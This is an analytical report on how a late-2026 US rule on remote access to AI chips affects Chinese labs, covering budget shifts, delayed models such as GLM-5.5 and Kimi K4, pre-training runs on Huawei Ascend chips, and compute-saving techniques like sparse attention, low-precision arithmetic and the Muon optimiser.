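The H200s arrived too recently for much to be known about their effect on models. Ten thousand of them are enough for a training run the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, but they would take about four years to complete a run the size of xAI's for Grok 4. Any flagship model that ByteDance or Tencent trains on them would probably appear in 2027.

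On 17 November Kress said Nvidia was no longer shipping H200s to China and expected to sell none there in the next quarter. She gave no reason. In August Nvidia had also assumed it would have no data-centre computing revenue from China in the following quarter, but it then had $2.4 billion, so the new forecast doesn't rule out a resumption.

Chinese companies may still be getting weaker chips. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules and have a combined list price of over $35 billion. These orders may not lead to sales, since large orders for the H20 in 2025 never did.

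### The first weeks of the remote-access rule

The US government announced the remote-access rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Much of what is known about its effects comes from Reuters reports, republished or summarised in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), 陳's *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (2026) and AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). The table separates public statements from anonymous ones.

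| Company | Reported change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Next Hunyuan model will take longer | Executives, on the record |
| Tencent | May move up to half of its 2027 Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers | Two anonymous sources |
| Alibaba | May lower its target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity | Chief executive, on the record |
| Alibaba | Moving part of its Nvidia budget to Chinese chips, with more for its own T-Head unit | Two anonymous sources |
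| ByteDance | Moving part of its Nvidia budget to Chinese chips, with more for its own designs | Two anonymous sources |
| TSMC | Suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers | Two anonymous sources; TSMC says only that it will comply with the rules |
| Nvidia | Asked manufacturers to stop sending servers to four Southeast Asian countries | Financial Times report |
| Moonshot | Cancelled its $150 million Indonesian contract | Report by The Information, unconfirmed by Moonshot |
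| Moonshot | Kimi K4 may slip to mid-2027 | Anonymous sources |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 missed its November date and may slip into 2027 | Anonymous sources |

#### Budgets

Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to one source, which is a little over a third of its capital spending in the third quarter of 2026. Huawei would remain its largest Chinese supplier, and more money might go to Enflame, a chipmaker Tencent backs. If Tencent lost all access to Nvidia, most of the budget would move to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba planned to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia hardware overseas, but the sources gave no figure for Alibaba or ByteDance.

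None of the three had decided how much to move, because they were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule. The sources also warned that Chinese chipmakers could not keep up with demand. A company can therefore change its budget in a few weeks and still wait much longer for the chips.

One source expected Tencent's overall spending to fall in 2027. But Tencent's executives had said publicly, two days after the government announced the rule, that capital spending would stay near its peak through the year. The public statement is better evidence, although Tencent may have revised its plans since, and the source may have included spending on rented chips.

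Eddie Wu of Alibaba acknowledged that the restrictions made the supply of computing uncertain and might affect products in 2027. They could well be one reason for the company's lower data-centre target, and its negative free cash flow could be another. Wu said on the day the rule took effect that Alibaba was already training the next Qwen model on T-Head chips, so the use of those chips is not a response to the rule.

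#### TSMC's suspended orders

TSMC told staff to halt affected Chinese orders for chips made with 16-nanometre or more advanced processes unless the customer has an American licence, according to Reuters' sources. TSMC can no longer clear these designs with its own checks under the new rule. The customers can generally still order chips on 28- and 40-nanometre processes, provided the designs use no high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. These limits rule out competitive AI chips, most of which use 7-nanometre processes or better. The Financial Times reported that Samsung had also suspended some shipments to Chinese customers.

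Some Chinese AI chip designers, which the reports don't name, had still been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November, according to another anonymous source. Huawei, by far the largest Chinese supplier, relies mainly on SMIC, so the suspension threatens at most about a fifth of domestic output, and less if some of the smaller designers also use SMIC. But it comes just as the big technology groups want to spend more on their own chips. Chips for phones, televisions and cars are also at risk, according to *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* (Morales, 2026).

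### The delays to GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It then aimed for the end of the year, and Reuters' sources said the new restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4 instead, built on its existing model of about 750 billion parameters.

The rule can't easily explain why Z.ai missed its November date. A model due that month should have been nearly finished when the rule came into force, and existing data centres had 90 days to apply for licences. One source instead attributed the delay to American labs getting better at stopping Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models. GLM-5.5 is also about four times the size of its predecessor, and training at a new scale often takes longer than planned. The rule is a more plausible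 cause of any further delay in 2027.

Moonshot has released a major model about every six months since July 2025, so Kimi K4 would be due around January 2027. Sources told Reuters that the interval could grow to a year or more if Moonshot lost its overseas computing, which would push K4 to mid-2027 or later. As of early December, K4 was not yet late.

The timing makes the warning harder to interpret. With 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, pre-training another model the size of Kimi K3 would take about one to two months, so Moonshot could finish pre-training before the 90 days end in February if it had a cluster that size and its data were ready. On 750 H100s, just under the licence threshold, the same run would take 14 months or more. A delay to mid-2027 is therefore plausible if Moonshot had not yet started the main run or needs the chips for months of post-training.

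Moonshot is looking for alternatives and has reportedly signed up another supplier in the region, increased its rentals in Europe and planned talks about training on Chinese chips. Renting in Europe avoids the extra controls on chip shipments to five named countries, but the licence threshold still applies there.

### How much the rule has caused so far

Because of the 90-day period, the first effects are mostly cancelled or reconsidered plans for future computing. None of these reports describes a data centre switching off a Chinese customer's existing cluster. Companies may return to their earlier plans if BIS approves most licence applications. If it refuses them, the clearest effects should appear in models due from spring 2027.

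ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and that the government announced the rule four days later. Even without the rule, Nvidia had reasons to be more careful about sales in Southeast Asia. If it did ask manufacturers to stop sending servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, the halt may go further than the law requires, since the rule exempts eligible American companies there.

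The companies may also have started adapting before November. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, so the companies knew that renting might not last. If they bought Chinese chips or avoided foreign contracts for that reason, a comparison of the weeks before and after 19 November would miss it.

Still, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China". Executives have some interest in blaming Washington for slow progress, but also good reason not to alarm shareholders. His remark is the strongest public evidence that rented chips mattered to large companies as well as start-ups.

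### Which companies are most exposed

| Company | Dependence on computing rented abroad | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | High; rents its training compute and prefers foreign suppliers | Rented chips in China; possibly training on Chinese chips |
| Alibaba | High for recent models, according to anonymous sources | Its own T-Head chips |
| ByteDance | High for recent models, according to anonymous sources | Its own chips, Huawei, Cambricon; about 10,000 H200s |
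| Tencent | Substantial, share unknown | Huawei, Enflame; about 10,000 H200s |
| Z.ai | Unclear | Unclear |
| Baidu | Unclear | Its own Kunlun chips |
| DeepSeek | Apparently low | Stockpiled Nvidia chips; Huawei |
| Meituan | Apparently low for LongCat-2.0 | Its cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips |
| Huawei | None known | Its own Ascend chips |

Moonshot is probably the most exposed. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3. Moonshot has no chip business of its own, and Reuters' sources said computing available in China could not fill the gap.

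Alibaba and ByteDance may have more rented computing to lose, but they can buy Chinese chips in bulk and decide which of their own projects get the Nvidia chips they already have. ByteDance can also keep renting chips for TikTok's recommendations. The large companies' purchases could make matters worse for Moonshot, because smaller labs can't rent the Chinese chips that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent buy for their own use.

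## Training tests on Chinese-made chips

Companies that lose their rented Nvidia chips can turn to Chinese ones, which they already use for much of their inference. Several developers have also pre-trained language models entirely on Chinese chips. In the best-documented runs, 6,000 to 8,000 Huawei chips reached utilisation of 30% to just over 50%, about what Epoch AI considers typical for large runs. But those models date from 2025 or earlier, and none took much more compute than DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

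### Why training is harder than inference

Inference can run on separate groups of chips, but pre-training needs thousands of chips to work together. After each batch, the chips have to combine their calculated adjustments to the model before any can continue, so the slowest chip delays all the others.

Training also takes far more memory than inference, which needs only one or two bytes for every parameter. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AsyncHZP*, a paper from ByteDance's Seed team, count 18 bytes per parameter in training: 2 for the parameter itself, 4 for its latest adjustment, and 12 for a more precise copy and two running averages. A model with 36 billion parameters therefore takes up 648 gigabytes in training, which would fill ten of the 64-gigabyte chips the team used. The chips have to split this data and keep sending each other pieces of it. Chips inside one of the team's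 servers exchange about 400 gigabytes per second, but the links between servers carry only about 25.

Small errors also matter more in training than in inference. Chips do most of the arithmetic with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which they round coarsely. A rounding error in inference affects one answer, but in training it changes the parameters, and every later update builds on the result. TeleChat2, a model from the state-owned operator China Telecom, went through roughly 1.7 million updates. To limit rounding errors, ByteDance's system adds up the chips' adjustments in 32-bit format.

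When a chip fails, an inference service can move its users to another server, but a training run usually stops and restarts from the last saved copy of the model. If each chip failed once every ten years on average, a cluster of 8,000 would have a failure about every 11 hours.

### CANN and CUDA

CUDA is the software platform for Nvidia's chips. It provides ready-made code for common operations, tools for writing new ones and a library for exchanging data between chips. Huawei's equivalent for Ascend is CANN. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MindVL*, match the two almost part for part:

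| Purpose | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made operations | cuDNN | aclNN |
| Exchanging data between chips | NCCL | HCCL |
| Templates for fast new operations | CUTLASS | Ascend C, high-level |
| Detailed programming | CUDA C | Ascend C, low-level |
| Optimising a whole model | TensorRT | Graph Engine |

Although they work at Huawei, Chen and colleagues write that CANN lacks many less common operations, third-party tools and community support. Popular training software for Nvidia chips doesn't run directly on Ascend, and it performs worse after a simple conversion. For example, convolutions, which are common in image models, ran slowly in CANN 8.0, so the team replaced them with equivalent matrix multiplications.

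The team also compared its training software with a popular framework used with Nvidia chips. Models trained on the same data with the two frameworks scored within 1.5 points of each other. This suggests that Ascend's precision is adequate, but the runs were short and an error could take much longer to show.

### A field study of serving models

The most detailed independent account of CANN's weaknesses is about inference. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes running two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on one server with 16 Ascend 910 chips. One version graded other models' answers, and the other could also read images.

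Both eventually worked, and the second matched or beat its reference scores on two image benchmarks. But Yu had to make twelve changes to the source code of the Ascend version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Yu groups the problems into eight classes, including missing operations, unstable advanced features and unhelpful error messages.

Many of the faults came from combinations of features. Splitting a model's layers between groups of chips worked for some models, and so did image input, but apparently nobody had tested the two together with this type of model. One bug corrupted the output without producing an error message. A fault like that would do much more harm in training, where a developer might notice it only after weeks of computing.

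Under sustained load, the chips sometimes reported memory faults that shut the service down. Yu added a program that checked the server every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. Throughput peaked at about four simultaneous request streams. With six, each stream ran about five times slower.

Yu took no controlled measurements and tested only one server, one series of software releases and two unusually demanding models. Later versions have probably fixed some of the bugs. Still, the study lends some support to Yu's conclusion that engineers' time is the main burden of moving to Ascend.

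### DeepSeek's code for the Ascend 950

DeepSeek has shown how fast an Ascend chip can run with carefully written code. On 26 November 2026 it updated FlashMLA, its open-source library for attention, the part of a model that relates tokens to each other. The new code runs sparse attention, which skips much of the input, on the Ascend 950. In prefill it reached up to 425 trillion operations per second, about 98.5% of the chip's peak, according to 第一财经.

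These figures imply a peak of about 430 trillion operations per second. Huawei advertises 1,000 trillion in 8-bit arithmetic, so DeepSeek's code probably uses 16-bit numbers. Even near its peak, Huawei's chip can be slower than Nvidia's H800, on which DeepSeek's notes for the same library report up to 640 trillion for sparse prefill, about 65% of the H800's peak.

One fast operation also doesn't make a fast training run. Prefill takes a single pass through the model. Training adds a backward pass to calculate the adjustments, which takes about twice as much arithmetic and needs different code. Even if DeepSeek optimised attention in both directions, the rest of the model would hold the chip back. Suppose attention accounts for 30% of the arithmetic and everything else runs at 35% utilisation. Raising attention from 50% to 98.5% would then have only a modest effect on the total:

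Before: 1 ÷ (0.3 ÷ 0.5 + 0.7 ÷ 0.35) ≈ 38%

After: 1 ÷ (0.3 ÷ 0.985 + 0.7 ÷ 0.35) ≈ 43%

Time spent waiting for other chips and recovering from failures would lower both figures.

### Ascend and Nvidia hardware

The figures for the 910B2, A100 and H800 in this table come from Chen and colleagues. The figures for the other chips are manufacturers' specifications or analysts' estimates, except the 950DT's speed, which is derived from DeepSeek's result.

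| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 trillion | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s |
| Ascend 910B2 | 376 trillion | 64 GB | 1.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia H800 | 989 trillion | 80 GB | 3.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 910C | About 780 trillion | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | About 430 trillion | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | About 2,500 trillion | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s |

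In 16-bit arithmetic, the 950DT is barely faster than the 910B2 and much slower than the 910C. Its main improvement for training is support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, which earlier Ascend chips lacked. A developer who can keep training stable at that precision, as DeepSeek did with V3, could get roughly twice the speed from a 950DT as in 16-bit.

Sources disagree about the links between older Ascend chips. Chen and colleagues write that the 910B has no equivalent of NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, and relies on an ordinary connection that carries 64 gigabytes per second. That can't be true of every 910B server, because China Telecom describes Ascend training servers that connect eight chips with Huawei's HCCS links. Huawei advertises a link speed of 2 terabytes per second per chip for the 950, similar to Nvidia's 1.8 for the B300.

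In 2025 SemiAnalysis compared Huawei's 384-chip system, CloudMatrix 384, with an Nvidia rack:

| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 Ascend 910C | 72 Blackwell |
| 16-bit operations per second | 300 quadrillion | 180 quadrillion |
| Total memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW |

Huawei's system has 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's but draws nearly four times as much electricity. It also spans several racks, so it needs 6,912 optical modules to carry data as light, whereas Nvidia can connect the chips in its single rack with copper cables. Optical modules are a common cause of failures, as China Telecom found.

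### Full pre-training runs on Chinese chips

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Pre-training compute | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom's TeleChat2 | 115 billion | 10 trillion | 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Up to about 8,000 Ascends | 34–36% |
| Huawei's Pangu Ultra | 135 billion | 13.2 trillion | 10.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 8,192 Ascends | Over 50% |
| Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE | 718 billion, 39 billion active | Unclear | Unclear | About 6,000 Ascends | 30% |
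| ByteDance's Seed-OSS | 36 billion | 12 trillion | 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Chinese chips, maker and number unpublished | 34–50% in speed tests |

#### TeleChat2

*Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of a training run on Chinese-made chips. China Telecom had trained the previous TeleChat on 640 Nvidia A100s, then moved to a Shanghai cluster of about 8,000 Ascend chips. The largest setup with a published utilisation figure used 6,144 of them.

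Utilisation fell from 36.3% on 512 chips to 33.8% on 4,096. Each group of chips handled some of the model's layers and passed its results to the next group, so groups sat idle at the start and end of every batch. The team reduced this idle time by giving each group several separate blocks of layers, which let it start work sooner. With more blocks per group, utilisation was 34.1% on 6,144 chips.

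The report lists 184 hardware failures during pre-training. Optical modules caused 19% of them, high-bandwidth memory 18%, and the chips' arithmetic cores 3%. At the published utilisation, 6,144 chips would need three to four months for the run, so there were probably one or two failures a day. The report also gives an average of four days between failures for the core hardware. Both figures can be right if most failures came early or didn't stop the run. The longest uninterrupted stretch was 12 days.

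For comparison, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, or nearly eight a day. Per chip, that rate is no better than China Telecom's, although the two companies may have counted differently. The difference is clearer in diagnosing failures. Wang and colleagues say that error codes were hard to interpret and that they lacked good tools for finding the machine where a problem started, which prolonged the downtime.

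The model was respectable for its time. Before post-training, it beat Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5-72B on eight of 19 benchmarks. Huawei engineers helped optimise the training, so a company without their support might have done worse.

#### Huawei's Pangu models

Huawei reported the highest utilisation, over 50% for Pangu Ultra. Other companies may struggle to match that figure because Huawei makes the chips and has better access to their inner workings than any customer. Huawei also said it had eliminated sudden jumps in the model's error by changing how the model rescales values between layers.

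Pangu Ultra MoE used only 30% of its chips' peak computing speed in training. In a mixture-of-experts model, different chips hold different experts, so every token has to travel to the right chips and back. ByteDance also found lower utilization for this design on its chips, with 27% for a mixture-of-experts model with 100 billion parameters and 46% for a dense model. The lower figures matter more for frontier training because nearly all the leading Chinese models are now mixture-of-experts models.

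Even so, 30% utilisation is not far below the 35% that DeepSeek achieved with V3 on Nvidia H800s, measured against the chips' 16-bit peak. The larger disadvantage is that Huawei's chips are slower. If its 6,000 chips were as fast as the 910B2, they would take five and a half months to repeat the pre-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 30% utilisation. The same number of H800s would take about two months at the same utilisation.

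A company that trains on several kinds of Ascend chip at once can lose further computing power. In *ETH*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested clusters that mixed the 910B2 with the slower 910B3, which has the same amount of memory. Existing methods give the faster chips more of the model's layers, but those chips run short of memory before they have enough work, which left up to 32% of their computing power idle. The researchers gave the faster chips more data instead, and training ran up to twice as fast.

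#### ByteDance's Seed-OSS

ByteDance released its Seed-OSS models in August 2025 but didn't publicise which chips it had trained them on. On 3 December 2026 Zhu Wenjia, a manager at Seed, said at a scholarship ceremony that the company had completed the models' pre-training on Chinese chips, according to 东方财富网's *字节Seed：未来国产算力可能会为大规模训练提供关键支撑* (2026). *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026) describes his talk as the first systematic public account of the team's technical thinking by one of its managers.

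The 40% utilisation figure for a Seed-OSS model comes from Bai and colleagues, who measured 40.4% for a version with 9 billion parameters. They used an "alternative AI accelerator", which they contrast with Nvidia-style GPUs but don't name. It was very probably an Ascend 910B3, judging by the specifications they report: 64 gigabytes of memory and more than 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Yu, Zhao and colleagues rate the 910B2 about 1.2 times faster than the 910B3, which puts the 910B3 at about 313 trillion, and both have 64 gigabytes.

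The 40% figure comes from a speed test on 256 chips, not from the full training run. The version with 36 billion parameters, the size ByteDance released, reached 46%. That fell to 42% on 1,024 chips, mainly because inputs varied in length, which left some chips idle. At that speed, 1,024 chips would have needed nearly eight months to pre-train the released model, so ByteDance probably used a larger cluster.

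The paper's new method added about five to seven percentage points for the dense models. It keeps the most frequent exchanges inside a server and spreads the rest of the data across many servers. Dividing everything in the 36-billion-parameter model among eight chips would take 81 gigabytes of memory per chip, more than each one had. ByteDance's arrangement on 256 chips needs about 29 gigabytes per chip, which leaves room for intermediate results.

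ByteDance has done better on Nvidia clusters, where its MegaScale training system, built in 2023, exceeded 55%, according to 钛媒体's *字节公开AGI自研路线* (2026). The two results come from different models, so the gap can't be attributed to the chips alone.

#### LongCat-2.0

Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which first appeared as LongCat-2.0-Preview, may be the largest model pre-trained on Chinese chips. If the run took two million accelerator-days, it would have used Meituan's whole cluster of 50,000 chips for 40 days.

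A run of that size would test reliability much more than the others did, because at TeleChat2's failure rate per chip, a cluster of 50,000 chips would have more than ten hardware failures a day. If Meituan kept it running efficiently, that would be better evidence for Chinese chips than anything Huawei has published, but outsiders can't calculate the cluster's utilisation to check.

#### A reported failure

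In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing anonymous sources, that DeepSeek had tried to train its planned R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but never completed a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek reportedly went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend for inference. This was only one model at one company, but DeepSeek's engineers are among the best in China at this kind of work.

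### Fine-tuning and serving are easier tests

Press accounts of progress on Chinese chips often group together very different achievements. One article by 第一财经 covers ByteDance's pre-training of Seed-OSS, DeepSeek's attention code, and the adaptation of MiniMax's M4 model to Huawei and Alibaba chips. Only the ByteDance work involved training a model.

Other claims are about training, but only further training of an existing model. Huawei's MindVL is an example. Chen and colleagues built its largest version, which has 671 billion parameters, from the finished weights of DeepSeek-V3 and a vision component from Alibaba, then trained the combination on about 106 billion tokens. They describe the model as trained "end-to-end" on Ascend chips. By the usual formula, their training took at most 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1% of the compute DeepSeek had already used to pre-train V3.

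Z.ai said it carried out the whole training process for GLM-Image, its January 2026 image generator, on Huawei servers. A language-based part of the model, with 9 billion parameters, plans the image, and a second part, with 7 billion, fills in the detail. But Z.ai built the first part from an existing language model, GLM-4-9B. Using Huawei's Ascend chips to teach that model to generate images was a substantial project, but much smaller than pre-training a flagship language model.

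Fine-tuning and serving models on Ascend chips are still useful tests, because the developer has to get the model's operations working and learn the software. But they don't show whether thousands of chips can stay synchronized through months of training.

### The distance to frontier training

In June 2026 Shen wrote that none of China's top models were known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips. LongCat-2.0 is the most likely exception, but the main independent leaderboards don't include it. Seed-OSS was never a ByteDance flagship.

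No publicly reported training run on Chinese-made chips has used nearly as much compute as the largest American runs. Pangu Ultra, the largest whose model size, token count and number of chips are known, used about a fiftieth of the compute of xAI's Grok 4. At 30% utilisation, a run the size of Grok 4's would take about three and a half years even on 50,000 chips, each a third as fast as an H100.

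No developer has published a full training run on the Ascend 950, or utilisation figures for a run on more than about 8,000 Chinese chips. Nobody seems to have published the most informative test either, which would be to pre-train the same large model once on Nvidia chips and once on Chinese chips, then compare the time, cost and quality.

Developers expect to attempt larger runs soon. Zhu said the next generation of Chinese chips may provide key support for larger-scale training, and that the experience with Seed-OSS would help ByteDance train on them at that scale. The brokerage CITIC Securities expects Chinese chips to meet the training and inference needs of more large models in 2027, according to Yicai Global. Alibaba could provide an earlier test, as it says it is already training its next Qwen model on its own T-Head chips. If it publishes the number of tokens, chips and chip-hours,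 outsiders can calculate how efficiently a Chinese chip trained a flagship model.

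## Experiments on getting more from the same compute

Chinese-made chips can't yet support the largest training runs, so Chinese labs also try to reduce the computation they need. They have changed how models divide their parameters among experts, how models use earlier parts of long inputs, how precisely chips store numbers, and how training adjusts the parameters. Most published tests found savings of between a tenth and a half, with much larger savings for very long inputs.

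### More and smaller experts

The developer of a mixture-of-experts model can divide the same parameters into a few large experts or many small ones. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), MiniMax's report on its M2 models, compares the two. The baseline had 32 experts per layer and used two of them for each token. The other version had 128 experts per layer, each a quarter of the size, and used eight for each token. Both models had 17.8 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active, and trained on 500 billion tokens, so each took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP to train.

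Smaller experts allow far more combinations. There are 496 ways to choose two experts from 32, but more than a trillion ways to choose eight from 128.

| Benchmark | 32 experts | 128 experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 19.6 | 24.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 29.7 | 32.5 |
| KorBench (reasoning) | 14.1 | 14.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 39.8 | 40.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 27.4 | 27.8 |

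Only the mathematics result is a clear improvement. The 2.8-point difference on HumanEval amounts to about five of its 164 problems, and the other differences are under a point.

When Moonshot designed Kimi K2, it measured how much compute it could save by adding experts. It kept the number of active experts fixed and varied the total. A model with 48 experts for every active one needed 41% less compute to reach the same prediction error than a model with eight for every active one, but only 13% less than a model with 32. The savings shrink as the number of experts grows, while the memory needed to hold them keeps increasing.

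More experts can also mean more traffic between chips. ByteDance reported in 2025 that this traffic could take up 47% of the running time of popular mixture-of-experts models. Its Comet software starts calculating with the first data to arrive while the rest is still on its way. Whole models ran 1.71 times as fast on average with Comet as with existing software. The calculations stay the same, so quality should not fall.

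China Telecom and Huawei raised training throughput for Xing4.1-Preview by 15–30%, partly by adapting the model's design to the strengths of the Ascend 910C chip, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026).

### Sparse attention

With full attention, a model compares every token with all earlier ones, so doubling the input's length quadruples the work. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones.

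The difficulty in sparse attention is choosing the right earlier tokens without using much compute. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a method in which a small "index branch" gives every earlier token a rough relevance score and uses the scores to pick the most promising blocks of neighbouring tokens. The "main branch" then runs ordinary attention on those blocks alone.

*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) compares other labs' variants of this design. DeepSeek's indexer makes one selection for all the attention heads (copies of the attention mechanism that work in parallel), while MiniMax's makes a separate one for each group of heads. Alibaba's Qwen Sparse Attention merges the index entries of neighbouring tokens before scoring them, so the scoring takes less compute.

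#### Counting the operations

MiniMax's newest model, M4, has 128 attention heads and accepts inputs of up to a million tokens. Its index branch picks 128 blocks of 16 tokens, so each token is compared with at most 2,048 others, according to 雷峰网's *中国模型的大规模 RL 终于跑通了*. On a million-token input, the average token has half a million tokens before it. The number of pairs for each head is therefore:

Full attention: 1,000,000 × 500,000 = 5 × 10¹¹

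Sparse attention: 1,000,000 × 2,048 ≈ 2 × 10⁹

That is about 240 times fewer pairs, but the index branch still has to scan the whole input. In M4 it uses 16 heads and merges index entries so that there are a quarter as many. It also does only one operation per pair, the comparison, whereas full attention does a second one to add in the other token's content. If all these operations cost the same, the totals for one layer are:

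| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 128 × 2 × 5 × 10¹¹ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Sparse attention: choosing blocks | 16 × 5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 4 | 2.0 × 10¹² |
| Sparse attention: using them | 128 × 2 × 2 × 10⁹ | 0.5 × 10¹² |

Sparse attention therefore takes about a fiftieth of the work, and most of what remains goes on choosing the blocks.

The saving for the whole model depends heavily on input length. M4's 66 billion active parameters use about 1.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token at any input length. If each attention head works with lists of 128 numbers, a common choice, full attention would add about 17 times as much on a million-token input. On an 8,000-token input, it would account for about an eighth of the total. MiniMax did most of M2's pre-training on inputs of around that length, so sparse attention would have saved little there. It saves far more when a model works as an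 agent or is trained on long tasks with reinforcement learning.

MiniMax's own measurements are also for very long inputs. The company says that with a million tokens of input, its M3 model used a twentieth as much compute per token as the previous generation, processed the input more than nine times as fast, and generated output more than 15 times as fast.

#### The effect on quality

DeepSeek ran the most useful test, because it used a full-size model. In September 2025 it further trained V3.1-Terminus, which has 671 billion parameters, with sparse attention that selects 2,048 tokens, and kept the rest of the training as similar as possible. The result, V3.2-Exp, scored 85.0 on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, the same as V3.1-Terminus. It gained about a point on one mathematics competition and lost 2.5 on another. DeepSeek attributed the losses to shorter reasoning, and said they disappeared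 when it compared versions with answers of similar length.

DeepSeek had also tested sparse attention from the start of training, on a model with 27 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. The sparse version beat the full-attention version on seven of nine general benchmarks. On inputs of 64,000 tokens, sparse attention ran up to nine times as fast as full attention in the forward pass and up to six times as fast in the backward pass.

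Cruder methods do worse. When MiniMax designed M2, it tried limiting some layers to a "sliding window" of nearby tokens. General knowledge scores didn't change, but the score fell from 90 to 72 on a test of finding common words in 128,000 tokens, and from 60 to 45 on a test of translating with the help of a grammar book. After post-training, the sliding-window model also did worse at software engineering, scoring 50.2 against 54.7.

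MiniMax concluded that no form of attention that used less compute reliably matched full attention, and it used full attention throughout M2. It soon switched to sparse attention, using it in 57 of M3's 60 layers and in all 68 attention layers of M4. Its founder, Yan Junjie, later described M3 as a failure but blamed the company's organisation, because only one department had worked on language models.

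In Kimi Linear, a research model Moonshot released in October 2025, three quarters of the layers keep a fixed-size summary of the input instead of looking back at individual tokens. The model has 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. It beat a full-attention model that Moonshot trained in the same way on 1.4 trillion tokens, and could generate text up to six times as fast after a million tokens of input. Tencent released HiLS-Attention in July 2026. According to the headline of 机器之心's *在数学上把稀疏注意力做对！腾讯Hy开源HiLS-Attention* (2026), it gets better results with less computation and can handle inputs 512 times as long as those in training.

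### Fewer bits per number

Training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones halves the memory the numbers take up and can double the speed of multiplication, but it increases rounding errors.

DeepSeek dealt with this in V3 by giving each small group of numbers its own scale, so that one very large value doesn't erase the detail in all the others. It also added up results at higher precision and kept sensitive parts of the model, such as attention, out of 8-bit. DeepSeek tested the method against 16-bit training on a 16-billion-parameter model trained on 1.33 trillion tokens and a 230-billion-parameter model trained on about 0.9 trillion. The prediction error for both stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit baseline, which DeepSeek considered within the normal randomness of training.

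Only the multiplications run twice as fast, so if they took up 70% of the training time, the run would be 35% shorter.

Four-bit numbers are harder to train with because they can take only 16 values. In a common 4-bit format, the next value after 2 is 3. If training nudges a parameter from 2 to 2.01, ordinary rounding turns it back into 2 and the change is lost. MiniMax used 4-bit numbers in M4's reinforcement learning, and one of its remedies was random rounding, which would turn 2.01 into 3 one time in a hundred and into 2 the rest of the time, so that the average is still 2.01.

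Brookings credits Moonshot with building 4-bit numbers into training, which it did in the post-training of Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025 so that the model could adapt to the rounding. The reported benefit was that the model wrote answers about twice as fast. The best-known controlled test of 4-bit pre-training is Nvidia's. In 2025, Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in 4-bit arithmetic. The model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 62.62% for an 8-bit version.

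### Better optimisers

An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's measured errors into adjustments to its parameters. The standard optimiser, AdamW, sets the size of each parameter's adjustment separately. A newer one, Muon, treats each large table of parameters as a whole and evens out the adjustment so that a few patterns don't dominate it.

Moonshot reported in February 2025 that the Muon optimizer needed about 52% as much compute as AdamW to reach the same prediction error. The models in that comparison had at most about 1.5 billion parameters. In a larger test, Muon made some attention scores grow out of control, so before training Kimi K2, Moonshot added a step that scales them back. MiniMax used Muon for the main weight matrices of M4 and AdamW for the rest.

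The saving may be smaller than Moonshot found. Later in 2025, Stanford researchers compared AdamW with other optimisers after carefully tuning each one. The best, including Muon, were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion.

Labs also combine such changes, as Alibaba did in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. That model took far less compute than its older counterpart, but the two differ in size, design and training text, so it is unclear how much any one change contributed.

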